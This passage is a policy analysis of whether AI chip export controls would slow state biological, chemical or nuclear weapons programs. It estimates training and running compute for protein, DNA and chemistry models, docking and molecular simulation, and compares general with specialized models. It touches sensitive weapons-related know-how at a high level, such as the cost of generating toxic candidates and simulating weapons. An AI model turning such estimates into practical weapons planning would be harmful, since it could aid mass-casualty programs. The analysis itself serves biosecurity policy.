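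The two sides also disagree about which kind of model would help a weapons program. Supporters of the controls mostly have general frontier models in mind, while the argument that cheap models are enough is about specialized tools. The answer may vary by country. A state with few trained biologists might gain most from a general model that explains and troubleshoots, whereas a state with established institutes might prefer a specialized tool that makes better predictions. If laboratory work is the main obstacle, neither kind will help much until the program solves its practical problems.

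Even when a model needs controlled chips, export controls won't stop a state that can smuggle them, rent them or make its own. The number of chips needed depends on the task. A smuggled shipment too small to train a frontier model might be ample for a protein model, so evidence that smugglers supply only a fraction of China's demand doesn't show that a weapons institute couldn't get enough.

Finally, other export controls might hinder weapons work more than chip controls do. The United States already requires licenses to export certain DNA synthesizers to countries outside the Australia Group, as BlueDot Impact explains, and it restricts some unpublished information about producing dangerous pathogens. In 2026 it also required Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Such controls have drawbacks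 too. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that sharing restricted test results with a Canadian colleague in New York can legally count as an export to Canada, which could delay or weaken the testing of AI models for biological risks. But controls on laboratory equipment and information can affect a program that already has all the chips it needs. If they delay such a program by more than a chip shortage would, officials who want to prevent biological weapons should prioritize them over chip controls.

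## How much compute it takes to train biological and chemical models

The compute needed to train AI models that might interest a weapons program varies by a factor of billions. A chemist can train a toxicity predictor overnight on hardware that most universities own. The largest biological models take months to train on hundreds of advanced chips, and the largest general-purpose model with a published compute estimate took more than 200 times as much compute as any biological model.

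### Estimating the arithmetic

Companies often keep their training compute to themselves, but outsiders can estimate it from two numbers that developers publish more readily: how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it learned from. A token is the smallest piece of data the model reads. In a protein model it is usually one amino acid, and in a language model it is a word or part of a word. The rule of thumb is:

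training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The training algorithm then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from AI training, gives a total of 5 to 8 operations per parameter per token for most language models and uses 6.

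Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, makes a good worked example. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model with 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25e24

That matches their own estimate. The rule is less accurate for EDEN, a DNA model from the British company Basecamp Research and Nvidia. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens using up to 1.95e24 FLOP. The rule gives 1.6e24, probably because it ignores the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. An error of 20% hardly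 matters here because the models' training compute differs by factors of thousands.

To turn FLOP into time, take a standard server with eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed:

8 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7e20 FLOP a day

Training a 1e22 FLOP model would take this server about five weeks, and a 1e23 FLOP model about a year. The server is only a unit of comparison, since the biggest models don't fit in one server's memory. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) also treats 40% utilization as typical, and prices an older chip with about a third of an H100's speed at $1.50 an hour. At that rate, 1e22 FLOP would cost about $34,000, 1e23 about $340,000, and Evo 2's final training run about $7.6 million.

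### From toxicity predictors to frontier models

Chemical models need so little compute that their developers seldom count it. A typical training run takes hours or days on a few graphics cards, or between 1e17 and 1e20 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, a generative chemistry model with ten million parameters takes about 3e16 FLOP to train on ten passes through a million molecules, at fifty symbols a molecule. An H100 at 40% of peak speed can do that in under two minutes. In practice it would take longer, because small models use large chips inefficiently. But even if more parameters and data raised the total compute a thousandfold, one H100 could finish within a day.

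Toxicity predictors are usually smaller still. They are trained on laboratory measurements, which exist for far fewer compounds than chemists have drawn or catalogued, so there is little data for training a very large model. Many run on ordinary processors.

The best-known warning about such systems is a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* reported that a drug-discovery system on an ordinary company server had proposed thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity within hours. This is good evidence that proposing such molecules takes little computing, but nobody synthesized or tested any of them, so the study doesn't show whether they would work.

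Protein structure predictors take more compute. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on eight V100s, which comes to between 3e20 and 1e21 FLOP, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of its own chips, or about 3e21 FLOP if they ran at 40% of peak speed. AlphaFold 2 solved a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, and a single server with eight H100s could do the same amount of computation as its training in a week and a half.

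Protein language models, which learn by predicting missing amino acids in sequences, vary widely in how much compute they take to train. ProtModernBERT, at the low end, took 20 hours on 96 of Nvidia's older A100 chips (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, *ProtModernBERT*, 2026). ESM3 and the Chinese model xTrimoPGLM-100B are near the top. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, gives about 6e23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B. By comparison, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model is about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's general model Grok 4. The newest protein language model of this size with open weights is ESMC 6B from Biohub, a research institute that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, which reproduces the model's technical description, gives 2.37e23 FLOP.

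| Model | Kind | Training FLOP | Basis of the figure | Time on one eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity predictors and generative chemistry models | Chemical | roughly 1e17 to 1e20 | Estimate from typical running times | under 9 hours |
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | Protein structure | 3e20 to 1e21 | Estimate from chips and running time | 1 to 4 days |
| ProtModernBERT (2026) | Protein language | 5.8e20 | Developers' figure, from Martínez and colleagues | 2 days |
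| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | about 3e21 | Estimate from chips and running time | 11 days |
| ESM2-15B (2022) | Protein language | 1e22 or more | Estimate by Epoch AI | 5 weeks or more |
| Evo 1 (2024) | DNA | 1.26e22 | Estimate by Brixi and colleagues | 7 weeks |
| ESMC 6B (open weights 2026) | Protein language | 2.37e23 | Developer's figure, via AlphaNeural | 2.4 years |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Protein language | 6e23 | Estimate by Epoch AI | 6 years |
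| ESM3 98B (2024) | Protein language and structure | 1.07e24 | Estimate in Brixi and colleagues | 11 years |
| EDEN 28B (2026) | DNA | up to 1.95e24 | Developers' figure, from Munsamy and colleagues | 20 years |
| Evo 2 40B (2025) | DNA | 2.25e24 | Developers' estimate, from Brixi and colleagues | 23 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General | 3.28e24 | Estimate by Brixi and colleagues | 33 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | General | 3.64e25 | Estimate by Brixi and colleagues | 360 years |
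| Grok 4 (2025) | General | about 5e26 | Epoch AI's published estimate | 5,000 years |

Several of these numbers are less certain than their precision suggests. Martínez and colleagues give 5.8e20 FLOP for ProtModernBERT, but the rule of thumb gives only 1.2e20 for the parameters and tokens they list, while their chips, running time and 48% utilization imply about 1e21. One H100 server could complete the training within four days on any of these three figures. For ESM3, the rule gives less than half the FLOP in the table, probably because the token count that Brixi and colleagues list leaves out repeated passes through the same data. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists 1.26e22 for all three sizes of ESMC, which can be right only for the smallest. The rule gives 2.2e23 for the 6-billion-parameter version, close to AlphaNeural's number.

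The table also covers only final training runs, not the experiments developers run first. Brixi and colleagues describe a lot of engineering behind Evo 2, including coordinating processes across many chips and checking that the arithmetic stayed accurate. A state starting from nothing would need several times the listed compute, plus people who can run a large cluster. Following a published method would reduce both needs.

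Frontier general models take far more computing to train than biological models. Grok 4 took about 220 times as much as Evo 2, roughly 2,000 times as much as ESMC 6B, and more than 150,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2. The real gap in 2026 may be larger, because companies disclose so little about their newest general models. But DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese general model when it came out at the end of 2024, took only about one and a half times as much as Evo 2. A developer that can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 has enough computing to train any biological model in the table.

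Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a Chinese company can still rent about 760 H100s. Those chips could do the computation for training ESMC 6B in nine days and for training Evo 2 in about three months. The computation for training Grok 4 would take them more than fifty years.

### The reporting threshold of 2023

The US government once set a much lower threshold for biological models, though for reporting rather than export control. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their most powerful models, including how they tested them for dangerous abilities and how they protected the weights. Until the Commerce Department wrote a permanent definition, the requirement applied to any model that took more than 1e26 operations to train, or more than 1e23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected a concern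 that a biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute.

Epoch AI checked its list of nearly a hundred biological models against the order. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about six, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. xTrimoPGLM's developers were in China, so an American reporting duty would not have applied to the model that most clearly qualified.

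Epoch AI also found a gap in the wording. All known protein sequences, about 7 billion averaging 200 amino acids each, total roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 1e25 FLOP is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein and the model would still not be "primarily" biological. The 1e23 threshold would therefore not apply, and the model would also fall below the 1e26 threshold. Galactica, a scientific language model trained with over 1e23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases, already fell into this gap.

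President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a few weeks before the Arc Institute released Evo 2. The smaller version of Evo 2 would have exceeded the order's 1e23 threshold only if its parameter count were rounded up. The model is named "7B", and training 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes just over 1e23 operations. *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial genes that compares DNA models by training compute, uses the true count of 6.5 billion parameters, which gives about 9.4e22.

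Reporting thresholds can be low because filing a report puts little burden on a developer. To prevent training at 1e23 FLOP, however, chip controls would have to keep a government from getting even a handful of servers.

### Growth since 2017

If training compute for biological models keeps growing, chip controls may eventually affect them. In its first analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year over six years, about as fast as for language models. At that rate, it would rise from the level used for a model like Evo 2 to above 1e26 FLOP in less than two years.

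By 2025 Epoch AI had data on more than 360 models, and Villalobos and Atanasov described rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown. In a more detailed analysis, Epoch AI separated protein and DNA language models from specialized predictors such as AlphaFold, because the top language models use about ten times as much compute. For each group, Epoch AI kept only models that ranked among the four largest when they were released, then looked for the month when the trend changed. Compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year for the language models after May 2021, and about 2.2 a year for the specialized models after May 2022.

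Those rates are estimated from 18 language models and 17 specialized ones, so the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's range for annual growth in training compute is 2.0 to 6.0 times for the language models and 1.1 to 7.4 times for the specialized models. If the analysis keeps the ten largest models instead of four, the order reverses, with compute growing by a factor of 4.3 a year for specialized models and 2.7 for language models. The slowdown is also less certain than it looks on the chart. A trend with a bend fits the data best, but the margin of error on that comparison doesn't rule out a trend without one.

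If training compute grew 3.7 times a year from Evo 2, the largest biological model would reach 1e26 around the beginning of 2028. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, that would happen in 2030, and at the high end in early 2027. Models released since Evo 2 fit the low end better. EDEN appeared about a year after Evo 2 and took slightly less compute to train, while the trend would have predicted a model of about 8e24 by then. ESMC 6B took about a tenth as much as Evo 2. A company might have trained a larger model privately, but developers of biological models usually publish their work, and the largest models they have described in 2026 are no larger than Evo 2.

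### Whether data or chips set the limit

A shortage of chips doesn't explain the slowdown well. Epoch AI noted in its first analysis that Meta and Google DeepMind, which built leading protein models, regularly trained models for other purposes with ten or a hundred times as much compute. They could have trained larger protein models but chose to use their chips for other work. University laboratories are short of chips, but they weren't training the largest biological models.

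A simple lack of data doesn't explain it either, at least for protein sequences. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held nearly ten times as many sequences as the largest training runs had used. But many of those sequences resemble one another, so adding more of them may teach a model little. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this by training more than 300 models, from 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. When trained on UniRef, the standard protein database, models that predict the next amino acid improved less and less as they grew. Models that fill in hidden amino acids tended to overfit, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Adding metagenomic sequences, which come from the mixed microbes in soil, seawater and similar samples, reduced both problems.

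Biohub took the same approach with ESMC. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, metagenomic data expanded the training set from about 50 million sequences to 2.8 billion. Biohub reports "non-diminishing returns to scale" up to 6 billion parameters, measured by how well the models identify which amino acids touch when a protein folds. This is the best evidence that larger protein models are again worth building, although it comes from the developer and concerns one kind of prediction.

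EDEN offers a more direct comparison of data sources. Munsamy and colleagues trained three pairs of models, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 350 billion DNA letters. One model in each pair was trained on Basecamp's own environmental DNA data and the other on the metagenomic part of Evo 2's dataset. Prediction error fell faster with added compute for the models trained on Basecamp's data. The design is sensible, but the paper is a preprint and Basecamp has a commercial interest in showing that its private data is better. Lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee more useful designs.

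Data limits specialized models more than compute does. AlphaFold learned from protein structures determined by experiment, and by Epoch AI's count the main database held only about 213,000 of them and grew 6.5% a year. AI-predicted structures are far more numerous, but a model that learns from them also learns their mistakes. In Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery*, lab scientist Paramvir Dehal similarly attributes the slow progress of large biological models to there being fewer datasets, which are highly variable and often organized very differently.

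Larger models have also not made smaller tools obsolete. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organization, found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models struggled with cases far from their training data. A developer who needs only one of those tasks done has little reason to spend millions on a bigger general-purpose biological model.

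So data has probably limited biological models more than chips have, but better data would also increase the need for chips, because a larger and more varied dataset makes a larger model worth training. By the rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the amount of data times the number of parameters. Ten times as much of each therefore needs a hundred times the compute, which would take a model like Evo 2 to about 2e26 FLOP. R&D World's *Basecamp partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA for genomic database* describes Basecamp's plan to increase known genetic diversity a hundredfold, with samples from more than 100 million species. If the new data proves as valuable as Basecamp hopes, a shortage of chips could for the first time become a serious obstacle to building the best biological models.

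### How far cheap training goes

Other researchers have been trying to get the same results with less compute. Martínez and colleagues found that ProtModernBERT matched or came close to ProtBERT, an older model, on several prediction tasks with about a tenth of the training compute. Their comparisons also show only a weak link between compute and quality at this scale. A 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 usually did best, although its estimated 9e20 FLOP was less than a sixth of ProtBERT's total. The researchers suspect that ESM2 did better because of better-chosen data and a better training setup.

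Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* summarizes two more extreme cases. A group at Genentech trained a model in 24 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for a day. It predicted how mutations affect proteins about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model that had taken over 15,000 times as many GPU hours. A group at Nostrum Biodiscovery trained a model with only 35 million parameters whose prediction error was comparable to those of ESM2-15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B. Because both results concern particular measures, they don't show that a tiny model can do everything a large one can. But a laboratory that needs only one kind of prediction may be able to get it for a few dollars' worth of computing.

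Some small models take a lot of compute to train. Biohub says its 600-million-parameter ESMC approaches the performance of ESM2-15B, which has 25 times as many parameters. By the rule of thumb, training ESMC took about 2.2e22 FLOP, more than the 7-billion-parameter Evo 1 took. Biohub trained the smaller versions for longer than was efficient to reduce the compute needed to run them. A laboratory that downloads the finished model can run it with less compute without having to train it.

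### General models that learn protein sequences

The newest evidence makes the division between biological and general models less clear. In November 2026, the researcher Xinming Tu tested whether general language models could predict the next amino acid in bacterial proteins (Tu 2026, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*). Tu chose little-studied proteins because a model could have read about famous ones in articles. Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, could make these predictions, but failed when Tu shuffled the sequences. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the test. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained both models on protein sequences at scale.

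The GPT-6 models that Tu tested showed no sign of such training, but they may have other useful protein skills. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same month about its own models, reports that they design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets.

A developer that already trains frontier models can add proteins to the training data with modest extra compute, since all 1.4 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate would be a small part of a large run. A government without a frontier-scale cluster can't add protein capabilities this way, but it can still train or download a specialized model. Tu found that Opus 5.5 only matched ProtGPT3-10B, the largest open protein model in the test. Chip controls would matter more for biology if general models moved well ahead of specialized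 ones on work that laboratories need, because matching the general models would then take a cluster that few governments could assemble without controlled chips.

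## How much compute it takes to run models and simulations

A weapons program that downloads a trained model doesn't need compute to train it, only to run it and any simulations that its scientists use to check the model's output. Weapons programs don't publish how much compute they use, but drug companies and protein engineers run large calculations every day and report their hardware and running times.

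Researchers usually measure compute in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. For ordinary processors, which the AI chip rules don't cover, researchers count core-hours. A modern server processor has dozens of cores.

### Predicting and designing proteins

Predicting one protein's structure takes seconds or minutes. In 2022, *ColabFold* could already predict nearly 1,000 structures a day on a server with a single GPU. AlphaFold 3 can also model groups of molecules. According to the program's *performance optimization* guide, an H100 takes 34 seconds to process 1,024 tokens (usually amino acids), and an older A100 takes 62. An input five times as long takes the H100 nearly 24 minutes, because the model compares tokens with one another and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the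 number of tokens.

Smaller chips are also good enough for predicting protein structures. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) reports an average of 25 structures every eight minutes from one RTX 5880 Ada, a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in China after the 2023 rule stopped it from selling a faster one there. That figure leaves out the search for related protein sequences, which AlphaFold 3 uses as clues. The search normally runs on ordinary processors and can take longer than the prediction. In *AlphaFast*, Perry, Kim and Romero moved it onto GPUs, which made the whole process about 23 times faster on one GPU. They report costs as low as 3.5 cents a structure, so ten thousand structures might cost $350.

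Designing a new protein takes more computing, because most candidates fail. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared seven open-source programs that design binders, proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. They estimated how many designs each program could produce in 24 hours on one A100, counting only those that passed a computer check. For PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs, the totals ranged from 54 to 1,247. For TNF-alpha, a target of arthritis drugs, four programs produced no passing designs and the best produced 57. Most of the team did this work at ByteDance, which also developed the program with the highest totals on most targets, but the difference between easy and hard targets appears for every program.

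Generating the candidate designs often took less compute than checking them. Four of the seven programs spent more than 85% of their running time on the check, which uses another model to predict whether a design will fold and bind as intended.

Passing one model's check is weak evidence that a design will work in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues ran several checking models on designs that other scientists had already tested experimentally, and the models identified largely different sets of the proteins that did bind.

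### Screening large libraries

Drug researchers often search a catalogue of molecules instead of designing one from scratch. The standard method is docking, in which a program tries a molecule in different positions against a protein's surface and gives each fit a rough score. Docking one molecule takes about one second on one core.

*Large-Scale Docking in the Cloud* (Tingle and Irwin, 2023) puts the cost of searching 4.5 billion molecules on processors rented from Amazon at about $25,000. With 4,000 cores, the search would take 13 days according to the paper's detailed comparison, or about a week according to its abstract. It would take seven weeks on the 1,000-core cluster in Tingle and Irwin's own laboratory.

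Newer methods avoid docking most of the library by docking fragments first and then examining only the larger molecules that contain promising ones. *V-synthes2* covers 36 billion compounds this way in about 38,400 core-hours, or less than $400 at a cent per core-hour. Docking every compound at one second each would take ten million core-hours. All of this runs on ordinary processors, so withholding AI chips can't limit access to it.

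Some AI models predict how tightly a molecule binds, which docking does poorly. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) timed a popular model, Boltz-2, at about 45 seconds per molecule on an L4, one of Nvidia's smaller data-center chips. At that speed, a single L4 would need more than 6,000 years to process 4.5 billion molecules. Their own model ignores three-dimensional structure and learns from past measurements of similar molecules. It takes 17.9 millionths of a second per molecule, so the same chip could process all 4.5 billion in under a day.

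STORM was more accurate than Boltz-2 on the largest of four benchmarks and about equal on the other three. Neither model was very accurate on the largest benchmark, where the correlation between predicted and measured binding was only 0.36 for STORM and 0.30 for Boltz-2. STORM also depends on earlier laboratory work. For one protein missing from its training data, its predictions had almost no relation to the measurements until Pandit and colleagues retrained it on results for 80 compounds. Still, a better method reduced the computing by a factor of about 2.5 million, far more than any difference between an American chip and a Chinese one.

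### Simulating molecules

Docking treats molecules as nearly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate. Molecular dynamics simulates this motion by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom a tiny distance, and repeating. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains that this takes so much compute because each step usually covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), while many biological processes take milliseconds. Even with steps of two femtoseconds, simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps.

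A simulation's time steps have to run in order, so a laboratory can't split a long simulation among a thousand chips by giving each a different stretch of time. It can divide the atoms among chips, but a typical simulation has only tens or hundreds of thousands of atoms, and as the laboratory adds chips, they soon spend too much time exchanging data. Extra chips are more useful for running many separate simulations.

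Chips that are better for AI can be worse for molecular dynamics. *GROMACS Unplugged* (Afzal, Kahler and colleagues, 2025) compared four Nvidia GPUs on six simulations of 20,000 to about a million atoms. The L40, which Nvidia sells partly for graphics, outperformed the A100 in all six, although its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,900 and the A100's is about 5,000. TPP therefore ranks the two chips in the wrong order for molecular dynamics, but the density test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in 2023 also covers the L40.

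One demanding use of molecular dynamics is the free-energy calculation, which compares how tightly two similar molecules bind to a protein. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computing in cancer drug discovery, estimates that each comparison takes from a few to several tens of GPU-hours. Proteins whose binding sites open only occasionally can take ten times more. A shortage of chips could matter for calculations this demanding. For example, the review describes a series of 10,000 compounds that would have taken about 80,000 GPU-hours to calculate in full, or 33 days on a hundred GPUs.

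The researchers in that case ran the calculations for only about 6% of the compounds, using a model trained on the results to choose which compounds to calculate next. They found roughly three-quarters of the best hundred compounds in under 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on a hundred GPUs. A laboratory short of chips could keep working this way, though it would miss some good candidates.

Molecular dynamics normally uses simplified formulas for the forces between atoms, which handle chemical reactions badly because reactions rearrange electrons. Density functional theory, the most common quantum-chemical method, calculates how the electrons are distributed. The compute it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with twice as many takes about eight times as long.

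*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional theory calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took "billions of CPU core-hours". Even two billion core-hours would occupy a 1,000-core cluster for more than 200 years.

Few governments would repeat this work, and none needs to, because Meta, which led the project, published the results along with AI models trained on them. These models estimate the same energies and forces with a small fraction of the compute. The license has some geographic restrictions, but they would do little to stop a government that has a copy. Like a published protein model, the dataset lets a laboratory with few computers benefit from an enormous amount of computing done elsewhere.

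### Running a trillion-parameter model

General models need far more memory than the specialized tools. Companies have published the weights of models with about a trillion parameters, among them Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The memory that the weights take up depends on how many bits store each parameter:

1 trillion × 8 bits = 1,000 gigabytes

1 trillion × 4 bits = 500 gigabytes

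Storing parameters in fewer bits makes a model slightly less accurate, though developers can reduce the loss by preparing for it during training. The chips must hold all the weights at once to run the model at full speed:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold 8-bit weights | Chips to hold 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 13 | 7 |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 8 | 4 |
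| B300 | 288 gigabytes | 4 | 2 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the conversations in progress. A standard server with eight H200s could run the 8-bit version for a small team, and one with eight H100s could run the 4-bit version. A laboratory with no AI chips could run the model on the main processors of a server with a terabyte of ordinary memory. It might produce a few words a second, which is slow for one person and too slow for a team to use.

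A single AI server can run a large model fast enough for a small team. A model like Kimi K2 uses only a few percent of its parameters for each token, so it does much less arithmetic than its size suggests. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its servers, with eight H800s (the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), could generate about 14,800 tokens a second or process about 73,700 tokens of input. Its model had about two-thirds as many parameters as Kimi K2 and used slightly more of them per token. A server working alone would be slower, because DeepSeek gained efficiency by spreading the work over many servers. But twenty scientists who each received 50 tokens a second would need only 1,000 tokens a second in total.

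### Agents that run for days

An agent is a model that carries out a long task by repeatedly planning, using other software and reading the results. It can run all night, while a model that only answers scientists' questions is idle most of the time. This heavier use is the best argument that inference could become scarce, and that a country with fewer chips would get less research done even with equally good models.

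*Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* is a rare paper that reports how many tokens and GPU-hours its agents used. The agents tried to improve AlphaFold 3's predictions for 238 groups of proteins by changing the related sequences it received, and they made between six and seven attempts per group. They used 840 million tokens, about 3.5 million per group, and 156 GPU-hours to run AlphaFold 3.

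At DeepSeek's speeds, one server would take about 3 hours to read that many tokens or 16 hours to write them, which is 25 to 126 GPU-hours. The agents therefore probably needed less compute for reasoning than for the structure predictions they requested. This comparison is rough because the chips and models differ, but it suggests that a laboratory with many agents may run short of compute for their tools before it does for their reasoning. A thousand agents each running one free-energy calculation continuously would occupy a thousand GPUs.

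Running the agents themselves can also take a lot of compute. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second continuously and reads ten for every one it writes, a hundred agents would keep about one eight-chip server busy at DeepSeek's speeds. Ten thousand would need about 800 chips, slightly more than the roughly 760 H100s that the remote access rule lets a Chinese company rent. A million would need 80,000, comparable to the cluster for training a frontier model.

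A state that wants an automated workforce of that size needs a lot of controlled chips. A biological or chemical weapons program may not want one, because a few dozen agents may already propose more designs than its laboratory can test. Thousands of agents could write software or search for security flaws around the clock, because a computer can test the results immediately. The argument about agents is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks and for weapons research that scientists can do mostly by simulation.

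### Nuclear and hypersonic simulation

Nuclear weapons design fits that description better than biology does, and it was BIS's first example. In 2022, BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations. It had listed five of them in 2019 because of their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which do at least a billion billion operations a second. It had added seven more in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons of mass destruction programs.

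Simulations of explosions and of hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound, divide space into small cells, calculate quantities such as pressure and temperature in each one, and advance them all by a tiny step in time. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Neighboring cells affect one another at every step, so thousands of processors have to exchange data constantly. These programs therefore need large machines with fast connections between processors.

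Simulations need precise numbers, so they normally use a 64-bit format, which carries about sixteen significant digits. A 16-bit format carries three or four at most. A small rounding error at each step can grow over millions of steps until the result is meaningless. AI training tolerates low precision much better, because the algorithm keeps correcting the weights and no single weight has to be exact.

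AI chips can be much slower at physics calculations that need 64-bit numbers. The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but only 34 trillion on 64-bit numbers, or 67 trillion for the matrix arithmetic that its specialized circuits handle. Nvidia cut 64-bit performance drastically in the B300, to little more than one trillion operations a second. The V100, released in 2017, does several times more. Programmers can combine many low-precision operations to imitate high-precision ones, which works well for some calculations and poorly for others.

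BIS's definition of a supercomputer fits these simulations better than TPP does. It covers systems that reach at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a limited space. Reaching the 64-bit threshold would take between 1,500 and 3,000 H100s.

AI chips can still help weapons designers in two ways. Chips such as the A100 and H100 are fast enough at 64-bit arithmetic to run traditional simulation programs. Designers can also train an AI model on the results of many slow simulations, use it to quickly approximate the results for thousands of variations, and run the full simulation only on the most interesting ones. The New York Times reported that Chinese nuclear weapons units sought Nvidia chips, which suggests that they saw some advantage in them.

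China doesn't depend on export-controlled chips for its supercomputers. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The next year China took first place with Sunway TaihuLight, which used more than 40,000 Chinese-designed processors. Its makers had started developing their own processors years before the American decision, but the decision showed Chinese officials why they might need them. Researchers have since described at least one exascale machine built from newer Chinese processors. China no longer submits its best machines to the international speed rankings, so outsiders can't say exactly how fast they are. They also can't say how much time weapons designers get on them.

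A state also does not need anything close to an exascale machine to build a nuclear weapon. The United States designed the warheads in its present arsenal before it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In June 1993 the fastest supercomputer in the world did about 60 billion 64-bit operations a second, and one H100 does several hundred times as many. Large simulations are more useful to a state that already has warheads and wants to maintain or modify them without test explosions, as China has officially done since 1996.

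For such a state, being able to make processors may matter more than having access to Nvidia's. BIS made its 2022 argument about modeling nuclear explosions when it explained why Americans would need a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. If China's next supercomputers need processors that its own factories can't produce in quantity, those restrictions on chipmaking will slow its nuclear simulations more than a ban on buying AI chips would.

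## Whether general or specialized models help a state weapons program more

How much a weapons program gains from either kind of model depends on what its staff can already do. Most research on uplift has studied novices, because companies and governments have worried most about AI helping a terrorist with no training, but a state can hire biologists and chemists. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* A trial of students using a chatbot may provide little evidence of how much the same chatbot would help a military institute, and even less of how much a protein model would.

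### A novice, a scientist and an institute

A novice has no laboratory training and often doesn't know what to ask a model. A trained scientist can judge a model's advice in one field but may know little about others. A state institute employs many such scientists, along with technicians and engineers, and can keep paying them for years while experiments fail.

Even with all of that, states have struggled. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), it lasted more than sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Its leaders invested heavily in genetic engineering from the early 1970s, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found little sign that this research had led to finished weapons by the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

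Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), blames much of this on organization. Secrecy kept scientists from sharing what they had learned. When the program moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed years to make the process work, even though they had the written procedures and colleagues who had done the job before. A chatbot that supplied the same procedures would not have saved them much time, but one that could work out why a batch had failed might have.

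Soviet experience is a better guide to the kinds of obstacles a state program would face than to how long they would last today. University students now routinely use commercial kits and instruments to do genetic work that was at the edge of Soviet science in the 1970s. The problems of scale, secrecy and testing have changed less.

The uplift measured in novices also can't be applied as a multiplier to skilled staff. A tool that raises a novice's chance of completing a step from 30% to 45% multiplies that chance by 1.5, but a technician who already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by a factor of at most about 1.11. An institute would gain mainly by working faster or by doing something none of its staff could do before.

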